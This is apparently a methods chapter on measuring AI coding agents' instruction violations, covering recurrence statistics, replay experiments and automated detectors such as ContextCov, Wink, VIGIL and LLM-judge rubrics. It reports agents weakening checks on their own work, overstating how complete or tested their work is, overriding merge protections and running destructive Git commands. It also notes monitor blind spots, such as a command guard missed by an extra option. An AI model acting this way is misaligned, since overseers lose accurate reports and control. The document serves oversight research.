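Comparing a project's violation rate before and after a fix usually overstates the fix's effect, because people tend to write rules after an unusually bad period. Imagine 1,000 teams whose agents all break the push rule on 5% of pushes. Each team has 20 pushes a quarter and adds a written rule if it sees three or more violations. By chance alone, about 75 teams will reach three, and their average rate that quarter will be 16%. The next quarter it will be about 5% again even if the rule does nothing, so a team comparing the two quarters would typically conclude that the rule removed about two-thirds of the violations. This is regression to the mean. A team can avoid this error by adding the rule to a random half of its projects first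 and comparing the two halves.

Dating a violation can be difficult too. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building an app with Claude. A program on the server was supposed to check every minute whether a scheduled concert had started and, if so, mark it as live. Claude's code misread the database's date format, and every check failed for 24 hours. The next day, Claude wrote a companion program with the same mistake and undid the repair to the original. A fix minutes later repaired only one of the two programs. Meiklejohn then added a rule to his CLAUDE.md file about verifying how code behaves when it runs. Some days later, he noticed that no concert had gone live automatically for two days.

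He noticed this failure after the rule was in place, but the incomplete repair apparently came before it, so the rule could not have prevented the failure. As with other violations, the failure should be dated by when the agent acted. A recurrence count should also cover the agent's mistakes, not their effects. A day's 1,440 failed checks all result from one mistake by the agent, so they count once.

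### Deciding which failures are the same

Meiklejohn writes at the start of his account that the bug happened five times, but he calls the last occurrence he describes the fourth. The count depends on what is considered the same bug, which could be misreading dates in one particular program or deploying any code that nobody had run against a real database. The count is higher still if the bug is defined as failing to check that a feature works, since he regards a later fault, which stopped people from selecting an album in the phone app, as the same failure.

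The documentation failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger show how much the definition of the "same kind" of failure can matter. On 24 September he added an automatic check for files that have to change together. Outdated counts of scripts and skills (instruction files that the agent loads on demand) turned up next, and he added checks for those on 3 October. He then found references to scripts by their old names, which he fixed on 9 October. Each check removed the narrow pattern it was written for, but a different form of outdated documentation appeared within one to nine days. The checks worked if "same kind" means the same pattern, but every fix failed if it means outdated documentation in general.

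A similarity score makes the definition of a recurrence explicit, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI tutor for Vietnamese schools, tested an agent on 500 financial-reasoning tasks. The agent adapted its notes from earlier tasks as it went, but it still failed 142 of them. For each failure, the researchers combined a description of the error with a diagnosis of its cause, then used a language model to convert this text into a list of numbers. They treated two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their lists was above 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

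By this rule, 115 of the 142 failures (81%) had at least one related failure later in the run. Only 73 (51%) had at least five, and 17 (12%) had at least twenty. The recurrence rate therefore depends on how many later related failures count as a recurrence. A threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 would also have given different figures.

A rule that requires only one match also finds many by chance when there are many failures to compare. Suppose the failures were unrelated, but any two had a 4% chance of scoring above 0.8 because all the tasks involved similar calculations. The first failure would have 141 later ones to match, and about 82% of all failures would have at least one later match. With a 1% chance per pair, the figure would be 46%. Chance can't explain all the matches, since at 4% per pair almost no failure would have twenty later ones. Some mistakes evidently came back often, but the 81%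 is a poor measure of how many.

The count also leaves out successes. The agent solved 358 tasks, and some of them presumably required a step that it had got wrong before, so it had a chance to repeat the mistake and didn't. If one type of calculation came up 50 times after the first error and the agent got one of them wrong, the rule would still count that error as having recurred.

Before using such a rule, a team can have two people judge a sample of pairs without seeing the scores. The team can then choose a threshold that matches their judgments, and also report the recurrence rate at a stricter and a looser threshold.

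### How long to wait before calling a fix successful

For each of the 118 failures in his ledger, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded whether a failure of the same kind happened again before 15 October. He marked a failure as not recurring only if at least seven days had passed since the fix. He marked 71 failures as unknown, 53 because fewer than seven days had passed and 18 because the records gave no evidence either way.

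| | Failures | Recurred | Did not | Unknown | Rate if no unknown case recurred | Rate if all did | Rate among known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 | 33% | 93% | 83% |
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong facts stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 95% | 91% |
| Rule violations | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 67% |

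The recurrence rate is between 33% and 93%. The rate among cases with known outcomes, 83%, is a poor estimate because a recurrence is counted as soon as someone sees it, while a fix is counted as a success only after a week without one. Suppose an owner fixed 40 failures long ago, and 20 of them recurred within a week. The owner fixed another 60 three days ago, and 15 of those have recurred so far. The known cases are the 40 old ones and those 15, so the rate among them is 35 out of 55, or 64%. Among the failures with a full week of follow-up, it is 50%.

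Counting only failures with enough follow-up removes this bias but discards data from recent failures. Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, can include those failures by using whatever follow-up each one has.

The 18 cases without evidence are another reason the true recurrence rate is probably lower than the measured one. A recurrence tends to produce a log entry or a commit, while an agent that gets something right the second time usually leaves no recognisable sign of success. But some of the 18 may have recurred, because repeats that the owner corrected in chat are also missing from the records.

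The seven-day limit is arbitrary and suits some rules better than others. An agent that commits code 20 times a day has many chances in a week to break a rule about running tests again, but a rule about monthly invoices may not apply even once. A limit such as "20 further opportunities" would make recurrence counts for the two rules more comparable, if the traces make it possible to count opportunities.

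Two language models coded the ledger separately, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi compared their answers on recurrence for 30 randomly chosen failures. The models agreed on 22 (73%), with a moderate kappa of 0.56. In all eight disagreements, one model answered "unknown" and the other cited evidence. They agreed on all 11 failures where both gave a definite answer. The models therefore disagreed only about whether the records contained enough evidence, which affects the bounds because every case that moves out of "unknown" narrows them.

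The ledger also doesn't show how often the failures would have recurred without the fixes. For 57 of the failures, the only fix was to correct a document, which does little to stop another from going out of date. A high recurrence rate among those failures doesn't show whether rules and checks work.

### Replaying a failure without its fix

For comparison, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five of the past failures. For each failure, he made two copies of his repository, one as it was just before the fix and the other with only the fix added. He then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy.

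| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a newer entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a destructive Git command | Program that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
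| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

The outdated counts are the only case in which the fix had a visible effect. The check blocked the commit and listed the wrong numbers, and the agent corrected them. Even this result is statistically weak. If the check had no effect, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three failures among the five completed runs occurred in the copy without it. A sixth completed run could have lowered that chance to one in twenty at best, so even a perfect result with three runs per copy would barely reach the usual 5% threshold.

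Three clean runs are even weaker evidence that a correction worked. An agent that fails 63% of the time will still produce three clean runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so the failures that didn't reappear may still be common.

He concludes that rules can outlast the failures they were written for, because newer models no longer make the same mistakes. This is plausible, but only one replay, the one about reversed decisions, tests it for a written rule. In the cover-letter case, both copies included the written ban on dashes, and only the automatic check was missing. The agent didn't try the destructive command in any run, so the blocking program was never triggered. The original failures also happened with different models, and a reconstructed task may lack whatever caused the mistake.

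The fifth replay failed because of a different standing instruction. The agent was supposed to stop and ask before doing inessential work close to a deadline. The repository copies were from an earlier date, but the computer's clock showed 19 October, so their deadlines looked imminent and the agent declined the task in all six runs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the task, but it gave a badly inflated estimate in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it.

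Replays are cheap enough to do on a larger scale. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, 50 runs in each copy would cost about $12 per failure. Fifty clean runs would rule out a failure rate above about 6% with the same confidence.

### A claim of zero recurrence

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, report that no mistake came back after they wrote a rule against it. Their team at Microsoft turned reviewers' comments on its agents' code into rules in a shared instruction file. They tracked nine classes of error, such as writing log messages in a particular way and forgetting to add a new internal connection to a security list. Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, each class had between six and ten sessions after its rule was added, for a total of 74 "session-exposures".

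Zero recurrences are consistent with a recurrence rate above zero. If each exposure independently had a chance p of a recurrence, the chance of seeing none in 74 exposures would be (1 − p)^74. This falls to 5% when p is about 4%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 4%. This limit is one-sided, and a two-sided interval would reach almost 5%. For a single class of error with no recurrences, the one-sided limit is 26% with ten sessions and 39% with six.

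The calculation assumes that people noticed every recurrence. If they noticed half, the overall limit doubles to about 8%, and the limits for single classes rise to between 52% and 79%. The agents also checked their work against the rules before a person reviewed it. The reviewer would not have seen a repeated mistake that this check caught, so the count of zero recurrences partly measures how well the check works.

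A bigger problem is that not every session gives an agent the chance to repeat a given mistake. For example, an agent can forget the security list only in a session where it adds an internal connection. Of the 11 sessions, four were for writing and submitting code, three for reviewing code, two for investigating incidents, and one each for architecture and maintenance. If the agents could repeat their mistakes only in the four coding sessions, each class of mistake had at most four relevant sessions, all without a recurrence. The upper limit for a class would then be at least 53%.

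The 74 exposures aren't independent either, because they count the same few sessions repeatedly. The last six sessions came after all nine rules were in the file, so they account for 54 of the 74. An agent that ignores the instruction file in one session may break several rules at once, and one that reads it carefully may follow them all. In the extreme case, where the agent either follows every rule in a session or breaks every rule, the evidence is only ten clean sessions, excluding the first, which came before any of the rules. The upper limit is then 26% of sessions.

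The study also did not measure how often the mistakes occur without the rules. Some of them may be rare, and an error that occurs in one session in 20 has a 60% chance of not occurring in ten sessions even without a rule against it. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group and too few cases to claim statistical significance, and they propose a controlled trial. Their result is consistent with the rules being very effective or doing little.

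### Comparing recurrence with a baseline

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes the comparison missing from the ledger and the Microsoft report. The researchers studied security weaknesses in code, grouped by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. They tested three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code), all running on the same open model, Qwen3.6.

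The experiment used 14 sequences of tasks. Each started with a task on which all three agents had written code that worked but was insecure. The agent saw which security tests it had failed, but not the name of the weakness, and had to fix its code. It succeeded in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%). It then did zero, three or six unrelated tasks, followed by two tasks prone to the same type of weakness. One was a variant of the original problem and the other was a different problem. The researchers ran each of these two tasks five times per condition. They also ran them with agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

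In a new session after the fix, the agents reintroduced the weakness in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents without the earlier failure and fix. This difference could easily be chance, so the correction had almost no measurable effect on later sessions.

Other ways of counting would have made the correction look successful. The agents avoided the weakness in almost three-quarters of later runs, which someone without a baseline might credit to the correction. Because every sequence began with a failure, a before-and-after comparison would show a fall from 100% to 26.7%.

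The table gives the results when the later task came directly after the fix.

| Condition | Variant of the same problem | Different problem, same type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure and fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the fix | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session as the fix | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session, after the agent wrote itself a note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

An agent that still had the fix in its context window applied it to a variant of the same problem, but not to a different problem with the same type of weakness. Whether a correction "held" within a session therefore depends on which failures count as the same kind.

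The note, which went into the instruction file that the agent loads in every session, is the condition closest to a standing instruction. Agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases when asked, and never without being asked. Across all the later tasks, notes reduced recurrence to 15.0%, a little over half the baseline rate. The benefit was clear on variants of the same problem but small enough to be chance on different problems. Nearly half of the notes mentioned functions or data fields that existed only in the original task.

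General advice helped less than specific advice. Adding all 218 principles from a well-known secure coding guide gave a rate of 24.2%, not clearly better than the baseline. When the researchers rewrote the relevant principle to say which kind of code it applied to and what to check, the rate fell to 16.7%. Someone whose agent keeps breaking a rule might therefore try stating when the rule applies before concluding that the agent ignores rules.

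Guo and colleagues also built a system that revises such principles after each round of failures. Recurrence was 11.5% when agents received the resulting library only at the later tasks and 24.5% when they had it from the start. Comparing these rates is misleading because having the library from the start often prevented the original failure. In 20 of 42 cases, the agent wrote secure, working code on every attempt at the first task, so there was no failure to repeat. The 24.5% comes from 17 harder cases in which the agent failed despite having the library. In those same cases, the rate without the library was 32.0%.

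Any improvement that prevents the easy violations can raise the recurrence rate in this way. Suppose a team's agents commit 80 kinds of violation that recur 10% of the time and 20 kinds that recur 60% of the time. That makes 20 recurrences among 100 kinds, a rate of 20%. If a better model stops committing the first 80 kinds, recurrences fall to 12, but the rate triples to 60% because only 20 kinds remain. The recurrence rate should therefore appear next to the number of first violations.

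The experiment is a limited guide to deployed agents because it used one model and short Python tasks, and the agents were making security mistakes, not disobeying a rule they had read. It also counted a run as a recurrence only if the code worked but was insecure, so code that didn't work counted as no recurrence. On the paper's main test tasks, the unaided agents produced working code only about half the time. A correction that made agents write more broken code would seem to reduce recurrence. To guard against this, the researchers also measured the share of code that worked when they tested their library, and that share did not fall.

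### How noticing distorts recurrence

The security tests in that experiment examined every run, but in ordinary use a repeat violation is usually caught only if a person notices it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule five more times after a correction, and the user has a 30% chance of noticing each violation. The user then has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of noticing none of them and believing that the correction worked perfectly.

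Relying on users to notice violations also means that recurrences are recorded late. If a user has a 30% chance of noticing each violation, they will first catch a repeat on the third or fourth one, on average. If the agent breaks the rule again on day two but the user doesn't notice until day nine, a study with a seven-day cutoff may already have counted the fix as successful.

A correction can change how closely people watch an agent. Suppose a user tells an agent not to push to main. The user will probably check the next few pushes and may catch violations they would have missed before, so an effective correction can look as if it failed. Another user may consider the matter settled and stop checking, so a useless correction can look effective because nobody records the recurrences.

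| | True rate before | True rate after | Noticing probability before | Noticing probability after | Recorded rate before | Recorded rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction works and the user watches more closely | 10% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| The correction fails and the user stops watching | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

Differences between users can also make failures look more persistent than they are. Tang and colleagues compared successive sessions in the same repository. The chance of a recorded failure in a session was 0.519 if the previous session contained one and 0.336 if it didn't. They interpret this as failures persisting from one session to the next, but a failure entered their data only if the developer objected to it, and some developers object more readily than others.

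Suppose all agents fail equally often, and a failure in one session has no effect on the next. Half of the developers are attentive, and their logs show a failure in 62% of sessions. The other half let more failures pass, so their logs show a failure in 20% of sessions. The table covers 1,000 sessions from each group.

| | Sessions with a recorded failure | Followed by another | Sessions without one | Followed by a recorded failure |
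|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive developers | 620 | 384 | 380 | 236 |
| Other developers | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 820 | 424 (52%) | 1,180 | 396 (34%) |

The totals in this example closely match the figures that Tang and colleagues found, although only the developers' habits persist. Attention would have to cause a threefold difference in recorded failures to explain the whole gap. That is a large difference, so attention more likely explains only part of the gap. Differences between projects could explain another part in the same way, since agents presumably fail more often in some codebases than in others.

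Some of the persistence is probably real. Tang and colleagues also compared the kinds of failure in pairs of successive sessions that both contained a failure. All seven kinds were more likely to appear in the second session if they had appeared in the first. Badly formed commands and similar operating errors were 4.1 times as common as usual after a session with such an error, and faulty code was 1.6 times as common after a session with faulty code. The effect was weaker for broken constraints. The same kind of failure can return because its cause remains, as when a wrong file path causes errors in every session until someone corrects it. A developer's general readiness to complain can't easily explain this pattern, though a developer who cares especially about one kind of mistake could still produce some of it.

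Shuffling the order of sessions within each repository and recalculating the two chances is one way to separate the explanations. If the gap between 0.519 and 0.336 came only from stable differences between developers and projects, it would stay about the same, because shuffling doesn't change who wrote the complaints or which project they concern. If failures carry over from one session to the next, the gap would shrink. Gradual changes in a developer's attention could also shrink it, so the comparison works best over short periods in which the developer's way of working stayed the same.

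## Building an automated detector

Counts of violations and recurrences are inaccurate when they depend on a user noticing. An automated detector avoids that dependence. To build one, a team secures the traces, sorts its instructions into those a program can check and those that need judgement, and writes a check or rubric for each. It then chooses the unit to judge, runs the detector on all the traces, and has people review a sample of the results.

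### Securing the traces

Coverage is the share of agent activity whose traces reach the detector. To measure it, a team needs a count of sessions that doesn't come from the traces themselves, such as the model provider's bill. Suppose the bill shows 5,000 sessions in a month and the detector received 4,200 of them, so coverage is 84%. If 126 of the 4,200 contain a violation, the violation rate among them is 3%. The rate across all 5,000 could be as low as 2.5%, if none of the 800 missing sessions contains a violation, or as high as 18.5%, if all of them do.

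Neither extreme is likely, but the team should find out why the sessions are missing. If they come from a department whose laptops never upload their logs, and that department gives its agents the riskiest work, 3% is too low.

Leaving out traces at random does much less harm. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Meta ran on 10% of its coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 traces. If a team picks a sample of this size at random, the violation rate in the sample should be close to the rate in all traces.

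A trace can also be incomplete. To check the rule against unapproved pushes to main, the detector needs the user's messages, the agent's commands and their outputs, and the version of the instruction file that the agent loaded. Without the file version, the detector might apply a rule that the user added in June to a session from May. Agents also hand work to helper agents, whose commands may be in separate logs.

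The trace should also show who produced each message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs by teams of agents. In 25 of the 58 failed runs in one public collection, no agent wrote the final answer. The model provider's content filter had stopped the run, and the surrounding software printed an answer anyway. Each of these failures was still labeled in the collection as one agent's fault.

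Different tools store traces in different formats. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a detector called AgentPex, which first converts every trace into the same three parts: the agent's instructions, the list of tools it could use, and the sequence of messages and tool results. The later stages then don't depend on the trace's original format.

### Sorting the instructions

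Some instructions divide neatly into those a program can check and those that need judgement, but many need both.

| Instruction | What a program can find | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the tests before every commit" | Commits with no full test run since the last edit | Very little, once the definition names the test command |
| "Never push to main without my approval" | Every push to main | Whether an earlier message approved the push |
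| "Tell me if the task turns out bigger than we thought" | Nothing reliable | Whether the task grew, and whether the agent told the user |

For the push rule, a program can list the pushes and an LLM judge can read the conversation before each one. The list also gives the total number of pushes, which is needed to calculate the violation rate and which a judge looking only for violations would not provide.

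AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions. The model may extract only concrete rules that the text states directly, and returns nothing if there are none. For an airline's customer service agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its actions. AgentPex repeats the extraction for every trace, so two traces with identical instructions could get different rules. A team that wants a count should extract the rules once, have a person check them, and keep that list until the instructions change.

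A benchmark that checks only the outcome can miss broken rules. In the airline example, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings, the agent did so, and such a benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex found that the agent had broken its instructions by making subjective remarks and by four times writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them, a step from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task. Unless the instructions also require that step, skipping it may be careless but should not be counted as a violation.

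### Checks that a program can run

ContextCov, which Sharma built to turn instruction files into executable checks, first attaches to each line the headings above it, because headings can limit where an instruction applies. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then uses the headings to rewrite the line as a rule that makes sense on its own. Another model call sorts the rule into one of four kinds, which determines the form of the check.

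- For a rule about commands, the check intercepts the command before it runs.
- For a rule about coding style, it searches the structure of the code for a forbidden pattern.
- For a rule about how the parts of a program may depend on one another, it maps which files import which.
- For a design principle that none of these can capture, ContextCov writes a rubric for an LLM judge.

A coding agent writes the checks and tries them on the project's files. ContextCov rejects any check that fails to run, and developers can read and edit the rest before using them.

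In a test on 12 open-source projects, ContextCov produced 788 checks, of which only 93 (12%) needed an LLM judge. Real instruction files probably need a judge more often, because a language model wrote the files for Sharma's test and included only explicit rules that the projects' documentation or settings supported.

The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People reviewed a random sample of 384 flags and judged 82.81% of them correct. This review did not measure how many violations the checks missed. The precision could also be different on agents' work, because people wrote most of the existing code.

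Simple checks can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. The command guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository compares the text of each command with patterns for forbidden commands. It blocked harmless text that quoted a forbidden command, and did so again weeks later. It also missed destructive Git commands that contained an extra option.

Both errors happened because the guard treated a command as a string of characters. A better check would split the command into program, options and quoted text, as the computer does when running it. A team can also keep one list of commands the check must catch and another of commands it must ignore, and test the check against both lists whenever someone edits it.

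A correct check can still miss a violation if it doesn't cover the file where the violation occurs. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents removed a personal identifier from a file, then copied the identifier into the change log entry about the removal. The repository's scanner for such data did not cover the change log.

Some effects of a command don't appear in its text. In tests by *ActPlane* (2026), a detector that monitored the operating system found 77.2% of violations, while three other methods, including pattern matching on tool calls, found 34–40%.

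### Detecting and enforcing

A detector records violations, while enforcement prevents them or makes the agent correct them. The best-known ContextCov result involves both. An agent running on GPT-5.2 attempted 300 bug fixes with the instruction file in its context window. The checks found no violations in 67.0% of its final patches (sets of code changes). This figure rose to 88.3% when the checks also ran during the work and reported broken rules to the agent, which had up to five rounds to correct its code.

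The 67.0% figure measures the agent, while enforcement produced the rise to 88.3%. The same checks supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the agent could fix exactly what would be scored. Neither figure includes violations that the checks couldn't detect.

Sharma also tried a language model as critic, which read each patch and the instruction file and gave written feedback. With this feedback, compliance as measured by the checks was 50.3%, lower than with no feedback. The critic then graded the other patches and rated 29.2% of the unaided agent's patches free of violations, compared with 30.1% of those written with ContextCov. The checks put the unaided agent's compliance at 67%, and only they showed more than a slight improvement with ContextCov. Sharma suspects that the critic focuses too much on style. That is plausible, but nobody reports human verdicts on all of these patches,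 so neither detector's figure can be taken as the true rate.

Enforcement and counting also call for different treatment of ambiguous rules. ContextCov interprets them strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", which names one program for installing software packages, it blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project. This strictness is reasonable for enforcement, because a developer can override an unnecessary block. In a count, however, it records permitted commands as violations. A detector built for counting should follow the written definition and put doubtful cases in a separate category.

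If a team does enforce its rules, it should log every blocked attempt, so that the detector can still count it.

### Writing a rubric for an LLM judge

For instructions that need judgement, the team writes a rubric that tells an LLM judge how to decide. Researchers who examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the SWE-chat collection and some from their own work, wrote two detailed rubrics. The first covered agents that made their work look more complete or better tested than the trace supported. The second covered agents that weakened a check on their own work without the user's permission.

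The researchers gave a language model a plain description of each behaviour and a set of annotated traces. The model drafted a rubric for each behaviour, which the researchers rewrote by hand where necessary. Each rubric contains a definition, ordered steps, worked examples and a fixed answer format. For the second behaviour, the judge first looks for any check that was supposed to apply, such as a required review or a rule in the instruction file. It then decides whether that check governed the work, whether the agent did something to weaken it, and whether the user had knowingly agreed.

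Much of the rubric settles cases that a judge might otherwise decide inconsistently. "Just get it done" is not permission if the user never heard about the check. The agent's claim that a check didn't apply is not evidence that it didn't. Weakening a check counts even if the agent later restores it. A rubric for the push rule could use all three points unchanged.

The worked examples include a severe case, a mild one and one in which the agent could have misbehaved but didn't. In the mild example for the first behaviour, an agent added a link to a web page and listed it as verified, although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. A borderline case like this is more useful than another severe one for showing the judge what counts as misbehaviour.

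The judge, Claude Opus 5, had to write out its analysis with quotations before giving a verdict. It then answered three questions with yes or no.

- Was the behaviour present?
- Was that a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgements would fall on each side about half the time?
- Was the case severe, because the consequences were serious or the conduct was blatant?

The "tough call" flag is worth copying because a team can publish its rate with and without the flagged cases and send those cases to human reviewers first.

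The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had flagged as severe, and revised the rubrics' wording. They also compared the judge's verdicts with their own hand labels on a small set of traces. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, review each case flagged as severe. It wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

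Of all the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of weakening a check and 1.8% contained a severe case of overstating the work. Many sessions had no review or test for the agent to weaken, so the rate among sessions that did must be higher than 1.9%. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, possibly because that user's detailed review rules gave the agents more to break. The researchers warn against comparing models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

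Most of the effort went into removing false positives among severe cases. A sceptic that sees only flagged cases can remove flags but not add them, and the second pass that Tang and colleagues ran over their candidate failures could likewise only remove candidates. The table uses invented numbers to show how such a step could affect a count for 10,000 sessions, 300 of which contain a severe violation.

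| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Sensitivity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 240 | 180 | 75% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Judge and sceptic | 170 | 160 | 94% | 53% | 1.7% |

The sceptic makes each flag more trustworthy but moves the measured rate further from the true 3%. This is useful for finding convincing examples, but it harms an estimate of the rate unless you know how many cases the detector misses. The researchers published no sensitivity figure for their judges and told the judges to treat unclear cases as not severe, so the true rates could be well above 1.9% and 1.8%. Finding out how far above would require reading a random sample of the sessions that the judges left unflagged.

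Running a judge several times can catch some of the violations that a single run misses. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's documentation audit, three runs of the best model together found 63.8% of the known outdated statements, compared with about half for a single run. But all nine runs, across three models, missed the same 12 of the 47 statements. Repeated runs don't help with the kinds of violation that the models consistently overlook.

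### Choosing the unit to judge

The judges in the 8,600-session study gave one verdict per session, so a session with one violation counted the same as a session with ten. That works for reporting the share of sessions affected, but to measure the violation rate per push, the detector has to give a verdict on every push.

To judge a single push, a detector needs to see earlier messages too, because the user may have approved the push 50 messages before and then withdrawn the approval. *VIGIL* (2026) reports a test on 152 runs, with rules that depended on the order of events or on whether a value from one step reappeared correctly in a later one. Of these runs, 72 broke a rule. The VIGIL system, which applies formally written rules to the whole trace, caught 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. Two systems that examined one action at a time missed about half of the violations.

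An LLM judge that saw the full trace missed 24 violating runs. Its published score implies about five false alarms, so it raised somewhat fewer than VIGIL but missed many more violations. For a rule such as "run the tests before every commit", a program that checks the order of events is therefore probably the better choice, even though a rubric is quicker to write.

The comparison favours VIGIL in one respect, because it concentrates on the kind of violation VIGIL is designed for. Violations also made up nearly half of the set, so VIGIL's precision would be much lower in ordinary work, where they are rare.

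### Running the detector in production

Once the checks and rubrics work on a trial set, the team can run them on every trace it has, including old ones. It should record which version of the detector and which judge model produced each verdict. If someone rewrites a rubric in March, the team has to run the new version on January's traces too before comparing the two months, because otherwise any difference could come partly from the change in the rubric.

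People then review a random sample of the verdicts, which has to include unflagged cases. Reviewers should see the trace before the verdict, since someone who knows the detector flagged a push will tend to find a reason for the flag.

Nanda and colleagues describe the whole process at Meta, whose coding agent has "like" and "dislike" buttons. The team read hundreds of disliked traces to draw up categories of misbehaviour. It then built an LLM classifier for each category, using examples from users' complaints, and required a precision of at least 80%. The team ran the classifiers on about 42,800 traces sampled over five weeks, with these results.

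| Category | Share of traces flagged |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.02% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The first category comes closest to a violation, but it also includes answers that explained too much or missed the user's intent. At the minimum precision of 80%, about 12.8% of traces would be correctly flagged. The team doesn't report sensitivity, so we don't know how many missed traces to add to that figure.

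Some of the misses may be systematic. The classifiers run on traces whether or not anyone complained, but their categories and examples came from complaints. If users rarely notice that an agent skipped the tests, few of the disliked traces will include skipped tests, and a classifier built from those traces may not detect them. A team can reduce this problem by writing its rubrics from the instruction file and taking examples from randomly chosen traces.

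Wink, the system the paper is named after, corrects misbehaviour as well as detecting it. While the agent works, a second model periodically inspects the trace so far and, if it finds a misbehaviour, adds corrective advice to the agent's context. When Wink intervened only once, the agent recovered in 90.93% of cases, according to an LLM judge. There was no comparison group for this figure, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes recovered before the advice arrived.

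In a separate, more informative experiment, Meta switched off the advice for some sessions but left the detector running. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its inspections without advice and 15.14% with it, so the advice helped, though much less than one might expect from the 90.93% figure. In a larger trial, the advice reduced the number of times engineers had to step in per session by 4.2%.

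The detection-only sessions are also the right ones for measuring the agent's unaided behaviour. Their 18.61% figure is not a violation rate, because each inspection covers everything the agent has done so far, and one mistake at step 3 could raise a flag at step 5 and again at step 10. A team that inspects traces this way has to merge flags for the same mistake before counting violations.

### What the traces can show

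However accurate a detector is, it can find only errors that leave evidence in the trace. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained a message or observation that contradicted the agents' error before its consequences showed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or an automatic verifier flagged that something had gone wrong.

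These percentages describe failed runs, and an agent can fail without breaking any rule. A language model also did the annotation, with no published check of its agreement with people. The percentages therefore can't serve as limits for a violation detector. But the gap between them suggests that reading the whole trace would find much more than collecting the warnings that agents and tools raise. In the remaining 28% of runs, a detector would have needed information from outside the trace.

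Omissions are especially hard to establish from a trace. In the 8,600-session study, the researchers found that they had to check the entire trace to spot a skipped step. They decided not to measure laziness because they could seldom prove that an agent had neglected something.

The trace may also show clearly what an agent did but not whether the user approved. One agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections to merge its changes, and the user then asked for more changes without objecting. The user may have been happy with the shortcut or may never have seen it. The rubric can specify how to classify such a session, but it can't be used to determine what the user thought.

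Evidence outside the trace can sometimes show whether an agent followed its instructions, if the detector looks for it. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, the models could read both the current files and the history of changes. Across all nine runs, they found 30 of the 37 outdated statements that another current file contradicted, but only 2 of the 5 that could be recognised from the history alone. Five cases is a very small sample, but a check that fetches the relevant history and gives it to the judge is safer than one that relies on the judge to find it.

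### Privacy and cost

Traces contain whatever the user and the agent handled, including customer records, passwords and private messages. Sending traces to an outside company's model for judging discloses all of this data to that company. Programmed checks can run where the traces are stored and pass on only the results.

Passing on too little information can also make a detector's errors impossible to find. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi searched 74 session transcripts to see how often his guard had intervened, but extracted only counts because the transcripts contained personal data. The guard blocked 13 of 19 commands for deleting whole folders, but nobody can tell from the counts whether the other six were harmless or the guard missed them. A team could instead keep the flagged passages and a random sample of unflagged ones for a limited time, with access restricted to the reviewers.

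Programmed checks are also faster. In Sharma's experiment, generating feedback took an average of 27.7 seconds per task with ContextCov and 133.7 seconds with the language model critic. The agent needed 422 seconds per task with ContextCov and 328 without feedback, but the extra time comes from enforcement, and a detector that runs on traces afterwards doesn't slow the agent down.

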